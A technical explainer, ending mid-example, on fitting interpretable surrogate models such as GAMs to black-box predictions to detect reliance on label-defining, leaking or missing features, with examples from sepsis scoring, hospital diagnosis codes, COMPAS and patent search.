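# Using interpretable surrogate models to detect reliance on flawed or missing features

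## Flawed features and why test accuracy does not expose them

A machine learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples. Each example pairs some features (the inputs, such as a patient's age, temperature and blood values) with a label (the answer the model should give, such as "sepsis" or "no sepsis"). Developers usually set some examples aside as test data, fit the model on the rest (the training data), and then count how often its predictions match the test labels. A high score on the test data is the standard evidence that a model has learned something general rather than merely memorised its training examples.

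A test score does not show which features produced it, and a model can score well because of an input it should not depend on. Vendors often keep their models' internals private, and those of a large neural network are hard to interpret even with access, so an outside auditor may have only a black box, a model known just by a record of its inputs and outputs. One way to examine a black box is to fit a second model, simple enough for a person to read, to that record and use this surrogate to infer which features the black box depends on. How well this works depends on what is wrong with the feature.

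### Kinds of flaw

- A label-defining feature is an input from which someone computed the training labels by a rule. Bilirubin, a pigment that the liver clears from the blood, is label-defining when the label is a liver score that depends on nothing but the bilirubin level.
- A leaking feature carries information about the outcome that nobody would legitimately have at the moment of prediction, such as the diagnosis code for brain death in a model that is meant to forecast death in hospital.
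- A shortcut correlates with the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Crowd workers who wrote contradictory sentence pairs for language-understanding datasets used negation words so often that a model could guess "contradiction" without the first sentence of the pair.
- A wrongly coded or misnamed feature records something other than its name suggests. At Duke University's health system, as *RELEAP* (2025) reports, smoking status taken from diagnosis codes is markedly incomplete next to what patients said about themselves.
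- A missing feature matters to the outcome or to the model but is absent from the training data (a lung-cancer model built without smoking history), from deployment (a ward that does not measure bilirubin) or from the auditor's data (a vendor's model that uses nursing notes the auditor cannot get).

These categories can overlap. Riezler and Hagmann (2021), in *Validity, Reliability, and Significance*, a textbook on empirical methods, describe a breast-cancer prediction contest in which patient ID numbers predicted the diagnosis. The organisers had pooled data from several institutions, and the positive cases came exclusively from some of them, so the ID indicated the institution, which in turn predicted the diagnosis. The textbook classifies this as leakage, but it is also a shortcut by the definition above, since the correlation would vanish among new patients at a single clinic. Diagnosis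 codes can also be flawed in two ways. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, coders typically assign them for reimbursement after the patient has gone home, and the codes both under-record and over-record disease.

### The double use of a label-defining feature

Sepsis is an example of how a sound measurement can become a problem. It is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to infection. No single blood test can settle the diagnosis, so expert panels have written consensus definitions. Researchers who need to label thousands of hospital records turn those definitions into code.

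The 2016 definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, has two conditions. The patient must have a suspected or confirmed infection, which researchers infer from the first dose of antibiotics and the first blood culture. The patient must also score at least 2 on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), if there was no earlier organ trouble. SOFA grades six organ systems by thresholds on physiological measurements. The liver score depends only on bilirubin. A level up to 1.2 mg/dl scores 0, up to 1.9 scores 1, up to 5.9 scores 2, up to 11.9 scores 3, and anything higher scores 4.

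A model that predicts liver failure should have bilirubin as an input, just as a doctor who suspects liver failure should check it. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler, 2023) attributes the harm to double usage, where the measurement enters the data both as an input and in the label. The best possible fit to such data is the list of thresholds just given, which were already known. Because bilirubin completely accounts for the label, training does not push the model towards other signs of a failing liver. The model therefore breaks down where bilirubin is unavailable, as the paper confirms by blanking out that input in a neural network. The model is also useless for discovering warning signs that the definition omits.

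Many researchers would call all this leakage. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026), a systematic review, finds that studies routinely give their models the measurements used to diagnose the disease, "definitional components of the outcome itself", and treats this as a form of leakage. The wider usage is defensible, since information about the label does get into the inputs, but it obscures a difference that matters to an auditor. The usual check for a leak is whether the value would exist at the time of prediction. Bilirubin passes that check, so a team that carefully screens its inputs for leaks will still keep a feature that defines the label.

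The remedy also differs, because a developer can delete a leaking feature without losing any information that would be available when the model makes real predictions, whereas deleting bilirubin from a liver model removes the most relevant measurement. Hagmann and colleagues suggest either producing the labels without using the inputs, or forecasting the measurements themselves and applying the consensus definition to the forecast.

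Their experiments pair measurements and labels from the same moment, whereas most sepsis models are meant to predict sepsis hours ahead. They believe the problem carries over, because a patient's values now resemble the values a few hours later, and because dataset builders often fill gaps with the last recorded value. That seems right, but the circularity is weaker in a forecast, since a model that correctly predicts a rise in bilirubin has done more than apply a threshold to a known value.

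### Why no split of the data reveals it

Suppose that one rule *g* produced every label in a dataset, so that *y* = *g*(*x*) for each record, and that training succeeds completely, so that the model *f* is identical to *g*. The test error, which is the share of test records for which *f*(*x*) differs from *y*, is then zero. This holds whether the test set is a random tenth of the records, last year's admissions or the patients of a hospital that contributed no training data, provided the same rule labelled them.

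A clinician wants to know the share of patients for whom *f*(*x*) differs from their true condition *d*. When *f* equals *g*, this share is the error rate of the rule, and an analyst cannot calculate it from a dataset that does not record *d*. When *f* only approximates *g*, the test error measures how much the model differs from the rule, not from *d*.

Riezler and Hagmann also conclude that no splitting technique can reveal circularity if one deterministic function defines the relation between features and labels throughout. By contrast, a test set from another source, where the accidental correlation does not hold, will expose shortcuts, although such test sets are expensive and most datasets come without one. Even testing a model where a label-defining feature is not measured tends not to expose its reliance on that feature. The model would do badly on a ward that never measures bilirubin,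 but the rule cannot compute a liver score there either, so those patients drop out of the test data or enter with a filled-in value.

A simpler example with the same structure comes from autism screening. Two public datasets pair the answers to a ten-item questionnaire with a label for autistic traits, and published models reach accuracies above 95% on them. Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026), in *Label leakage unmasked*, cross-tabulated scores and labels for 7,129 people. Among the toddlers, the label is positive exactly when the total score exceeds 3. In the dataset of older children and adults, it follows a threshold of 6, with some exceptions. Apart from those exceptions, a model given the ten answers can work out the label from their total, however the records are split between training and test sets.

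The two researchers then removed the questionnaire and left only demographic and background items, such as age, sex and family history. Their best model's AUROC fell to 0.766. (The AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.) Three different families of models scored within 0.04 of each other, which suggests that the features limited performance and the choice of model hardly mattered. The labels still come from the questionnaire, so 0.766 measures how well the remaining items predict a questionnaire score, not how well they predict autism.

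### How common rule-made labels are in sepsis research

*Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* (Moor, Rieck and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the 22 peer-reviewed studies that met its criteria. Of these, 21 used rules to label patients as having sepsis. Twelve based their rules on Sepsis-2, an older definition that counts signs such as a fast pulse, fever and an abnormal white-cell count, and nine used Sepsis-3. In the other study, intensive-care clinicians labelled the patients themselves. Vital signs were among the inputs in 21 of the 22 studies and laboratory values in 13, and the rules are built from these kinds of measurement.

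That count describes how researchers made their labels but does not measure how much each model relied on the overlap. This must have varied, because some models used only a handful of vital signs, and several of the rules also required a diagnosis code or a blood culture that was not among the inputs. The review lists circularity among the field's four main challenges. It also notes that different sepsis definitions, applied to the same records, pick out largely dissimilar groups of patients, which makes it hard to equate any one definition with the disease. Only three of the studies validated their models on outside data, and by the argument above, even those three could not have detected a shared rule.

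The practice continues. Epic, a US supplier of hospital record systems, sells an Early Detection of Sepsis model that may be the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. Its second version was trained on Sepsis-3 labels, and its inputs include laboratory values, vital signs and the administration of medicines. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran this version silently on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and compared the same outputs with three sets of labels. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting and 0.85 under the definition designed for public-health surveillance.

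Only the rule for defining sepsis changed between these figures, while the patients and predictions stayed the same, so each figure measures agreement with a rule. This does not prove that the model merely reconstructs Sepsis-3. It ranked patients better by the quality-reporting definition, which Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that ran the test, had not used to train it.

### Models that depend on clinicians' decisions

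Leaks can also survive a careful split. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone, without vital signs, laboratory values or medicines. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, and about 2% of them ended in death. They split the data by admission date and allowed no patient to appear in both the training and test sets. All three of their models reached an AUROC of about 0.97 on the test data, better than published models that also used the rest of the record.

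Staff finalise the codes after discharge, when everyone knows how the stay ended. Test admissions carried the same hindsight as training admissions, so test accuracy could not expose the flaw. In one of the models, a random forest, the most important code was an encounter for palliative care and the second was do-not-resuscitate status. In another, built from boosted decision trees, do-not-resuscitate status came first. Both codes record that someone had already judged the patient's prospects to be poor. The 17th most important code in the boosted trees was superficial injury of the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that when a clinician takes the time to document a scratched eye, the patient is stable.

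They built these models to demonstrate the fault, so the result is not evidence about any particular product. But the practice is common. Of 92 frequently cited studies that used MIMIC data to predict an outcome within the same admission, 37 used diagnosis codes as inputs, although the database's documentation warns against this.

Correct timestamps would remove that leak but not a related problem. Doctors often order a lactate test because they suspect sepsis. The order is already in the record when the model runs, so nothing has leaked from the future, but a model that depends on it will be late to flag patients whom no doctor suspects of having sepsis. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that leakage checks and external validation both miss this problem. It is one of the shortcuts listed earlier, since the link between order and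 outcome depends on local habits of care.

The evidence on Epic's model is mixed. For an early version, Yang and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.62 over all predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, and 0.47, no better than guessing, once the evaluators dropped predictions that followed the first sign of planned treatment. The second version still performed well when Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, at least under the sepsis definition it was trained on. When they kept only predictions from before the first lactate order, its AUROC under Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. That cutoff also changes which patients remain and how many of them have sepsis, so the drop does not measure only the model's reliance on doctors' suspicions.

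In all these cases the investigators had information that an outsider may lack. Ramadan and colleagues could see the feature rankings of models they had built, and Ben Ammar and Karamti knew how the questionnaire is scored. By contrast, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the second version of Epic's model is proprietary and runs at hundreds of US hospitals. The vendor makes the full account of the model's development available to customers. An auditor without such access may have no training data, parameters or statement of the rule behind the labels, only a table that lists some inputs and the model's prediction for each patient. Can the auditor tell from that table alone whether the predictions depend on a label-defining measurement, or on something missing from the table?

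## Fitting an interpretable surrogate and measuring its fit and complexity

An auditor can fit a surrogate using only the table of inputs and predictions. The surrogate is trained to predict the black box's output, so the auditor does not need the labels the vendor used to train the model or any record of what later happened to the patients. Building the surrogate takes five steps.

1. Collect inputs of the kind that the black box normally receives.
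2. Record the black box's output for each of them.
3. Choose a class of models that a person can read, such as linear formulas, small decision trees or sums of curves.
4. Fit a model of that class to most of the records, with the black box's outputs in the place where a developer would put the labels.
5. Compare the surrogate's predictions with the black box's outputs on the remaining records.

The inputs don't have to come from the black box's training data. *Surrogate Models*, a Society of Actuaries article about insurance pricing, uses a new dataset for the second step of its procedure.

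Step 4 has to balance closeness against simplicity. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) writes the goal as a sum to be made as small as possible:

misfit to the black box on the chosen records + *λ* × complexity of the surrogate

The number *λ* controls how heavily complexity is penalized. When *λ* is zero, only the fit counts, and the surrogate may become too complex to read. When *λ* is very large, the surrogate is easy to read but no longer resembles the black box.

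Step 5 checks that the surrogate has not just memorised its records, so the held-back records should come from different people than the records used to fit it. The intensive-care data that Hagmann and colleagues used contain 404,075 measurement points from only 620 patients. Splitting these points at random would put nearly identical measurements from the same patient on both sides, which would make the check too easy to pass.

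The surrogate described so far is global, meaning that it approximates the black box across the whole dataset. Local surrogates approximate it only near a single case. LIME is probably the best known of these, according to *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023). Local surrogates suit a doctor who wants to know why one patient triggered an alarm, but an auditor who suspects that a model depends on bilirubin across the dataset would have to collect and reconcile many of them.

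### Free queries and fixed records

An auditor who can query the black box at will can make up inputs, vary one feature while holding the others fixed, and label as many examples as time allows. The extra examples help with surrogates that are sensitive to their training data, such as decision trees, where a small change in the data can alter an early split and everything below it. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) therefore generates and labels enough new inputs at each split that a second run would very probably choose the same split.

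Many outside auditors have only a fixed set of scored records. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) presents a method designed for this setting. One of its cases is COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores through a public records request to a county that used them. Researchers working from those records cannot get scores for hypothetical defendants.

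If two features always vary together in a fixed dataset, no experiment on that dataset can separate their effects. The dataset may also contain few examples in parts of a feature's range. For example, only 0.5% of the fewer than 7,000 people in the COMPAS data were over 70, so the surrogate's age curve above 70 is based on at most 35 people.

Adding more records of the same kind does not necessarily improve a surrogate's fit. ProPublica's file contained another 3,000 people with scores but no recorded outcome, and a surrogate can train on their records. When Tan and colleagues added them, the surrogate's typical error fell only from 2.0 to 1.98 on a scale from 1 to 10. With only 1,000 training records, the error was at most 2.1.

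### Scores, log-odds and class labels

Each record is far more informative if it includes the black box's predicted probability, not just the resulting decision. Suppose that a black box computes a probability of sepsis and raises an alarm above 0.5. If the auditor gets only the alarms, patients with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 look identical, and the auditor can't see the effect of a feature that moves a patient from one to the other.

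For classifiers, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, fit the surrogate to the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted probability. Near 0 and 1, even strong evidence barely changes a probability, whereas log-odds are unbounded. The choice of scale affects what counts as a good fit. The step from 0.99 to 0.999 is about as large in log-odds as the step from 0.5 to 0.91, so minimising squared error on this scale pushes the surrogate to match differences between patients whom any doctor would treat alike.

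Some vendors also stretch or compress their scores, and *Distill-and-Compare* undoes such distortions before fitting.

### Generalised additive models

The surrogates in most of this work are generalised additive models (GAMs). Write *m* for the surrogate's prediction and *x*₁ to *x*ₚ for the features. A GAM has the form

*h*(*m*) = *β*₀ + *s*₁(*x*₁) + *s*₂(*x*₂) + … + *s*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

Here *β*₀ is a constant and each *s* is a curve that depends on only one feature. The link function *h* converts the prediction to the scale on which the curves add up. For continuous scores, *h* usually leaves the prediction unchanged. For class labels, it is the log-odds, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. A reader can compute a prediction by hand by looking up the patient's value on each curve, adding the results to the constant and reversing the link.

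The curve for one feature is called its feature shape. Software subtracts each curve's average over the data and adds it to the constant, so each curve averages zero. A feature that the prediction does not depend on therefore has a flat line at zero, if the model has found the right curves.

This structure makes GAMs convenient for auditing. A plain GAM shows bilirubin's whole contribution to the prediction in one graph, whereas a decision tree may split on bilirubin in several places with different consequences. Two GAMs with the same features are also easy to compare, because an analyst can subtract one curve from the other. *Distill-and-Compare* uses this to compare a surrogate with an outcome model, a GAM fitted to the same people's actual outcomes.

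One way to build each curve is as a spline, a weighted sum of simple fixed bumps, called basis functions, spread over the feature's range. With as many bumps as data points, the curve could pass through every point, noise included, so the fitting subtracts a penalty for wiggliness from the measure of fit. The usual penalty is the squared second derivative of the curve, summed over its range, which is zero for a straight line and large for a curve that bends sharply. Simpson (2025) explains in *Method*, a guide for animal scientists, that a smoothing parameter for each curve sets the strength of the penalty, and that modern software chooses this parameter from the data, for example by minimising an estimate of the prediction error.

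Analysts can instead build each curve from short decision trees, each of which cuts the range of one feature at a few points and assigns a constant to each piece. The algorithm cycles through the features, each time adding a small tree that reduces the remaining error. The sum of hundreds of these trees is a curve made of many small steps. Because single trees vary a good deal with the data, analysts average the result over many random subsamples.

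Tan and colleagues compared tree-based and spline-based curves as surrogates for neural networks on five datasets, with topics ranging from bicycle hire to pneumonia. The two had almost the same fidelity. On a loan dataset, for instance, the typical error was 1.74 with trees and 1.71 with splines. They interpret the small differences as a trade-off in which trees follow sudden changes better but produce more jagged curves where data are sparse.

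Sudden changes in a surrogate's curves matter when the black box may depend on clinical thresholds. In another experiment, a network for pneumonia risk received blood oxygen and breathing rate only as coarse bins chosen by medical experts, while the surrogate received the original continuous values. The surrogate's curves still showed steps at the edges of the bins, although it had information about the bins only through the network's outputs.

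### What a sum of curves cannot represent

A plain GAM cannot express an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Tan and colleagues tested this with artificial data. They trained a network on a sum of separate functions of each feature, and the surrogates reproduced its outputs with a typical error of 0.07 to 0.08. After they added three interactions to the formula and trained a new network, the error rose to 0.35.

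Only some of the added terms changed the surrogate's curves. One was the product *x*₁*x*₂, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. For any fixed value of *x*₂, positive and negative values of *x*₁ cancel, so the average effect of the product is zero and the curve for *x*₂ did not change. Another interaction had a non-zero average, which visibly bent the curve for *x*₄. A feature that acts only through an interaction that averages to zero in this way would have a flat curve in the surrogate even though the black box depends on it.

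The kidney part of the SOFA score shows how this affects a real rule. It is the larger of two values, one from creatinine (a waste product in the blood) and one from urine output. Here, a measurement is normal if its value is 0 and severe if its value is 4. In a sum of curves, the predictions for a patient with two normal measurements and a patient with two severe ones must add up to the same total as the predictions for a patient with only creatinine severe and a patient with only urine output severe. Under the rule, the first pair totals 4 and the second totals 8. No choice of curves can therefore match the rule exactly, although a GAM can still come close if few patients have both measurements in the severe range.

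How well a GAM can fit a model depends partly on the link function. For example, an alarm might sound only if a patient has both an infection and organ failure. This rule is not a sum of one term per condition on the scale of plain outputs, but it nearly is on the log-odds scale, where the total can start at −30 and rise by 20 for each condition. One condition alone gives log-odds of −10, a probability of about 1 in 22,000, while both together give +10, a probability close to 1. A plain GAM cannot fit an alarm that sounds when exactly one of two conditions holds, whichever of these scales it uses.

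To capture interactions, the surrogate can include pairwise terms of the form *s*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ), each a surface over two features that an analyst can display as a heat map. These terms can express the kidney rule, the product, and the alarm for exactly one condition. They also make the surrogate harder to read, and 43 features form 903 pairs, so practical versions include only a few. Pairwise terms still cannot express rules that combine three or more features in a way that does not reduce to a sum of single-feature and pairwise terms.

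### Measuring fit

The general measure of fit for a GAM is its deviance. A model's likelihood is the probability (or probability density) that it assigns to the outputs actually recorded. Let *ℓ* be the logarithm of the surrogate's likelihood and *ℓ*\* that of the saturated model, which matches every output exactly and so has the highest likelihood available. The deviance is

*D* = 2(*ℓ*\* − *ℓ*)

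It is zero for an exact match and grows as the fit worsens. Since its size depends on the number of records, Hagmann and colleagues report the share of deviance explained:

*D*² = 1 − *D*(surrogate) / *D*(constant)

The constant in the denominator is a model that predicts the average output for everyone. A *D*² of 0 means the surrogate fits no better than that constant, and 1 means an exact match.

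For continuous outputs with normally distributed errors (the Gaussian case), the formula reduces to sums of squares. Let *b*ᵢ be the black box's output for record *i*, *m*ᵢ the surrogate's prediction and *b̄* the average output. Then

*D*² = 1 − Σ(*b*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)² / Σ(*b*ᵢ − *b̄*)²

This is the familiar *R*², computed against the black box's outputs in place of real outcomes.

Suppose a black box gives five patients liver scores of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 4, and the surrogate predicts 0, 0.2, 1, 1.9 and 3.9. The squared differences are 0, 0.04, 0, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.06. The black box's average score is 1.4, and the squared distances of its scores from that average add up to 11.2. So *D*² = 1 − 0.06/11.2 = 0.995.

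*D*² depends on how much the black box's outputs vary as well as on the surrogate's errors. If the same errors occurred on a ward where the outputs were 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, the denominator would shrink to 0.8 and *D*² would be 0.925. An auditor whose patients are mostly healthy will get a lower *D*² than one with a mixed group, even if the surrogate is equally close to the black box in both.

The root mean squared error (RMSE) avoids this problem. It is the square root of the average squared difference, here √(0.06/5) = 0.11 in the units of the score. A reader can use it to judge whether the typical error matters in practice, but cannot compare it across scores with different scales.

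For class labels, the simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of records on which the surrogate and the black box give the same class. In the example, it is 100% once the surrogate's predictions are rounded to whole scores. The agreement rate can differ sharply from *D*². With four patients, two with alarms and two without, a surrogate might give the first two an alarm probability of 0.9 and the others 0.1. Agreement at a threshold of 0.5 is then 100%, but the deviance is 0.84, compared with 5.55 for a constant probability of 0.5, so *D*² is only 0.85.

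Class imbalance can also inflate the agreement rate. About 76% of the test labels in the liver data were 0, so a surrogate that always predicted 0, without using any features, would agree with a black box that matched those labels about three-quarters of the time. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a partial remedy, which is to calculate fidelity separately for each class.

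All these measures cover only the available records. In some cases, a surrogate can be guaranteed to match the model exactly on every possible input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to convert a forest of decision trees into a single tree that gives identical predictions for every input. But their method requires the forest's own trees, which an outside auditor does not have.

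### Judging whether the surrogate class is adequate

A poor fit may mean that the surrogate is too simple, or that the audit data lack something the black box uses. To distinguish these, one can fit a more flexible model to the same records. *Distill-and-Compare* does this for four scores: COMPAS; the loan-risk ratings of Lending Club, an online lender; a Chicago police score for the chance of involvement in a shooting; and a published formula for the chance that someone stopped by New York police has a weapon. The table gives the RMSE of each surrogate on the scale of the score.

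| Black-box score (range) | Linear model | GAM | GAM with pairwise terms | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (1–10) | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club (2–36) | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago police (0–500) | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| New York stops (0–5) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

A random forest averages many large trees and is too big to read, so it serves here to indicate how much of the score the available features can reproduce. For Lending Club, curves fit much better than straight lines, and neither pairwise terms nor the forest improves the fit much. For the Chicago score, the forest fits better than the readable surrogates, which suggests that the police model contains interactions they miss. No model class gets the error for COMPAS below 2, so a more elaborate surrogate would not help there. The New York formula adds points for three circumstances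 of the stop, so even a linear model can copy it exactly.

### Fidelity and accuracy

A surrogate's fidelity is how closely it matches the black box's predictions, while its accuracy is how closely it matches real outcomes. Tan and colleagues showed the difference by training a large and a very small network on the same artificial data. The small network predicted poorly, with an RMSE of 0.48 against the truth, compared with 0.14 for the large one. Yet the small network's surrogates matched its predictions with an error of only 0.14, and their curves showed the crude version of the true functions that it had learned. An audit needs surrogates to behave this way, because a surrogate that corrected the black box's mistakes would hide them.

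Equal accuracy therefore does not prove fidelity. In their pneumonia data, the large network and its tree-based surrogate both had an AUROC of 0.822 on patients' real outcomes, but their predictions typically differed by 0.35 in log-odds. High fidelity does not ensure accuracy either. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates that reproduced a network closely but missed the part of its behaviour that made it more accurate than a linear model trained directly on the data. As a result, they predicted the real outcomes worse than the linear model did.

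Whether a surrogate's accuracy or its fidelity matters more depends on its purpose. *When stakes are high* (2020) builds surrogates that insurers could use in place of the original model, so it scores them on accuracy as well as fidelity and interpretability. An auditor who wants to know what a black box depends on needs fidelity first.

Even a surrogate with very high fidelity may not rely on the same inputs as the black box. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which tests open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, finds that agreement in predictions does not imply agreement about which inputs matter. Similarly, if a table of patient data lists body temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, two surrogates can match the black box perfectly while using different columns.

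### Measuring complexity

Analysts measure the complexity of many surrogates by counting the non-zero coefficients in a linear model, the terms in a GAM, the rules in a rule list, or the levels and nodes in a tree. *When stakes are high* limits its comparison trees to a depth of four, which allows at most 16 leaves.

Counting coefficients does not work for penalised curves. A spline may have 50 coefficients and still be almost straight, because the penalty stops them from varying independently. The effective degrees of freedom (edf) correct for this. In the Gaussian case with a fixed penalty, each fitted value is a weighted sum of the recorded outputs, so one can write

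***m*** = *A****b***

where ***b*** is the list of black-box outputs, ***m*** the list of fitted values and *A* the smoothing matrix that contains the weights. The edf is the trace of *A*, the sum of its diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry gives the amount by which a fitted value would move if the output for that same record rose by one. A rigid model hardly responds to any single output, so its entries are small. A model that passes through every point has entries of 1, and its edf equals the number of records.

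The smallest case has one coefficient *β* and a penalty on its square, a method known as ridge regression. Choose *β* to minimise

Σ(*b*ᵢ − *βx*ᵢ)² + 25*β*²

and suppose that the squared feature values *x*ᵢ² add up to 100. The solution is *β* = Σ*x*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (100 + 25). The fitted value for record *i* is *x*ᵢ*β*, so the weight of its own output in that value is *x*ᵢ²/125. These weights add up to 100/125 = 0.8. Without the penalty they would add up to 1, the ordinary count for one coefficient. The penalty has shrunk the estimate to 80% of its free value, and the coefficient counts as 0.8 of a parameter.

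A spline works the same way with more coefficients. *The cave of Shadows* (2015) describes the effective degrees of freedom (edf) of each basis function as its shrinkage factor, a number between 0 and 1, and the edf of the curve is the sum of these factors. For a smoothing spline in one feature, the edf ranges from 2, for a straight line, to the number of records, according to *Generalized Additive Model Selection* (2015). Wood (2020), in *Inference and computation with generalized additive models and their extensions*, fits a curve to yearly global temperatures with 50 basis functions, and the penalty reduces its edf to 11.7.

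The edf does not measure how simple a rule is. The liver score applies four thresholds to one feature, so a decision tree can express it with four splits. But the spline GAM that Hagmann and colleagues fitted to it has an edf of 100.92, because smooth curves need many basis functions to approximate sharp steps. Their GAM for the kidney score has an edf of only 19.99, even though it uses two features.

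The edf also does not measure how much a feature contributes. Adding any one of four further blood measurements to the liver model raises the edf by about 9 but leaves *D*² at 100%. The edf rises because it includes the extra curve's freedom to bend, even if the curve stays at zero.

The edf also doesn't determine how much added complexity a better fit justifies. A constant model is the least complex, with an edf of 1, but its *D*² is 0. When Hagmann and colleagues examined a network trained without bilirubin, one surrogate reached a *D*² of 39% with an edf of 46.58, and another reached 37% with an edf of 28.80. These figures don't settle whether two percentage points of fit justify about 18 more degrees of freedom. The comparison is straightforward only between models that fit equally well, where the model with the lower edf achieves the same fit with less complexity.

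### Searching for the smallest sufficient set

Hagmann and colleagues use both measures in that way. Their procedure for finding label-defining features has two steps, and the second checks whether the features found in the first flatten the curves of all the others. The first is a search:

1. List the candidate features and form subsets of them.
2. Fit a separate GAM to the black box's outputs for each subset, using only the features in it.
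3. Keep the subset with the highest *D*², provided that this is close to 1.
4. If several subsets tie, keep the one whose GAM has the lowest edf.

The same search works on a dataset's original labels if the analyst has them. In their lecture slides *Validity*, Riezler and Hagmann give an example from patent search, where a system ranks older patents by relevance to a new one. The training labels come from citations. An older patent scores 3 if it belongs to the same family of filings, 2 if the patent examiner cited it, 1 if the inventor did, and 0 otherwise. The features include yes-or-no indicators for the same three facts and two measures of text similarity, one from a neural network and one from word frequencies (tf-idf). The search ranked these five models highest.

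| Features in the GAM | *D*² | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| inventor, examiner, family | 100% | 5 |
| inventor, examiner, family, neural similarity | 100% | 6.33 |
| inventor, examiner, family, tf-idf | 100% | 7.95 |
| all five | 100% | 11.1 |
| examiner, family, neural similarity, tf-idf | 95% | 22 |

Four models tie at 100%, and the tie-break selects the three indicators that define the label. Without the inventor indicator, the GAM uses more than four times as many degrees of freedom and still fits worse.

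The tie in this table is partly due to rounding. On the records used for fitting, an extra feature cannot reduce the best attainable fit, since its curve could stay flat, and it will usually improve the fit slightly by chance. Before rounding, the largest subset would therefore tend to have the highest *D*², leaving no tie for the edf to break. The definition gives no tolerance for treating two fits as tied. An auditor could set one in advance, or compute *D*² on held-back records, where useless features bring no systematic gain.

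"Close to 1" has no stated threshold either, and a single cut-off would be hard to defend. In the patent example, a model that lacks one of the defining features reaches 95%. For the kidney score, 95% is the best result of the search, reached with exactly the right pair of features, creatinine and urine output. It falls short of 100% at least partly because the rule takes a maximum, which no sum of curves can express. The same value can therefore indicate a missing feature or an unsuitable surrogate class, and the auditor has to find out which, for instance by adding pairwise terms.

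The number of fits is a more practical obstacle. Five candidates have 31 non-empty subsets, but the 43 features in the intensive-care data have about 8.8 trillion, which would take roughly 279,000 years to fit at one second each. The definition permits a search over fewer subsets. There are only 13,287 sets of one to three features, which would take under four hours at the same speed. Three features would be enough for the liver or kidney score, but not for the total SOFA score, which adds up scores for six organ systems.

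Hagmann and colleagues instead shorten the list of features, keeping those with the strongest Pearson correlation with the target, a measure of how closely two quantities follow a straight line. For the liver experiments they cut 43 features to five. The shortlist is not very stable. When they used correlation with the liver labels, they selected bilirubin, two liver enzymes, a clotting test and the platelet count. When they used the outputs of a neural network that matched 97% of those labels, they selected bilirubin, the platelet count, two measures of circulation and urine output. Bilirubin was on both lists, so the difference did no harm in this case.

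Correlation can also miss a feature that the black box depends on completely. Suppose a model flags patients whose temperature is either too high or too low, and the data contain equal numbers of patients at 35, 37 and 39 °C. The outputs are 1, 0 and 1, so their correlation with temperature is zero. A GAM with temperature as its only feature would fit these outputs perfectly, but screening by correlation would remove temperature before the search. The relevant features are even harder to find for the alarm that sounds when exactly one of two conditions holds. If each condition is present in half the patients, independently of the other, neither correlates with the alarm, and neither helps a GAM by itself.

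An auditor can reduce this risk by screening features with the surrogate class itself. Fitting a GAM to each of the 43 features separately would find the temperature rule, and fitting one with a pairwise term to each of the 903 pairs would find the alarm. Both screens could still miss a rule that depends on three features only in combination.

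## Why the nullification of other features is evidence

Once the search has found a small set of features that reproduces the outputs almost exactly, the auditor fits a GAM with all the features and checks whether the curves for those outside the set are flat lines at zero. Hagmann and colleagues call this result "nullification", and when it occurs they conclude that the selected features define the label.

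A flat curve is weak evidence unless the feature predicted the label before the selected features were added, so the experiments include a comparison GAM without the selected features. In the patent-search data, Riezler and Hagmann first fitted a GAM with only the two measures of text similarity. It explained 62% of the deviance in the relevance labels (*D*²), and predicted relevance rose almost in a straight line with the tf-idf score. When they added the three citation indicators that define the label, *D*² rose to 100% and both text curves went flat. Text similarity does predict relevance, but it adds no information once the citations are included.

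Their definition requires putting every remaining feature back into the model. But in the clinical experiments they put back only the shortlisted features, so those runs give no information about the dozens of features the screening removed.

### Two correlated features

A small example shows why the flattening happens. Two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each have a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.7. The label is *y* = *x*₁.

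An analyst who has only *x*₂ fits a straight line to the label *y*. The slope, which is the covariance of *x*₂ with *y* divided by the variance of *x*₂, is 0.7, and *R*² is 0.7² = 0.49. By ordinary standards *x*₂ is a strong predictor, although the rule does not use it.

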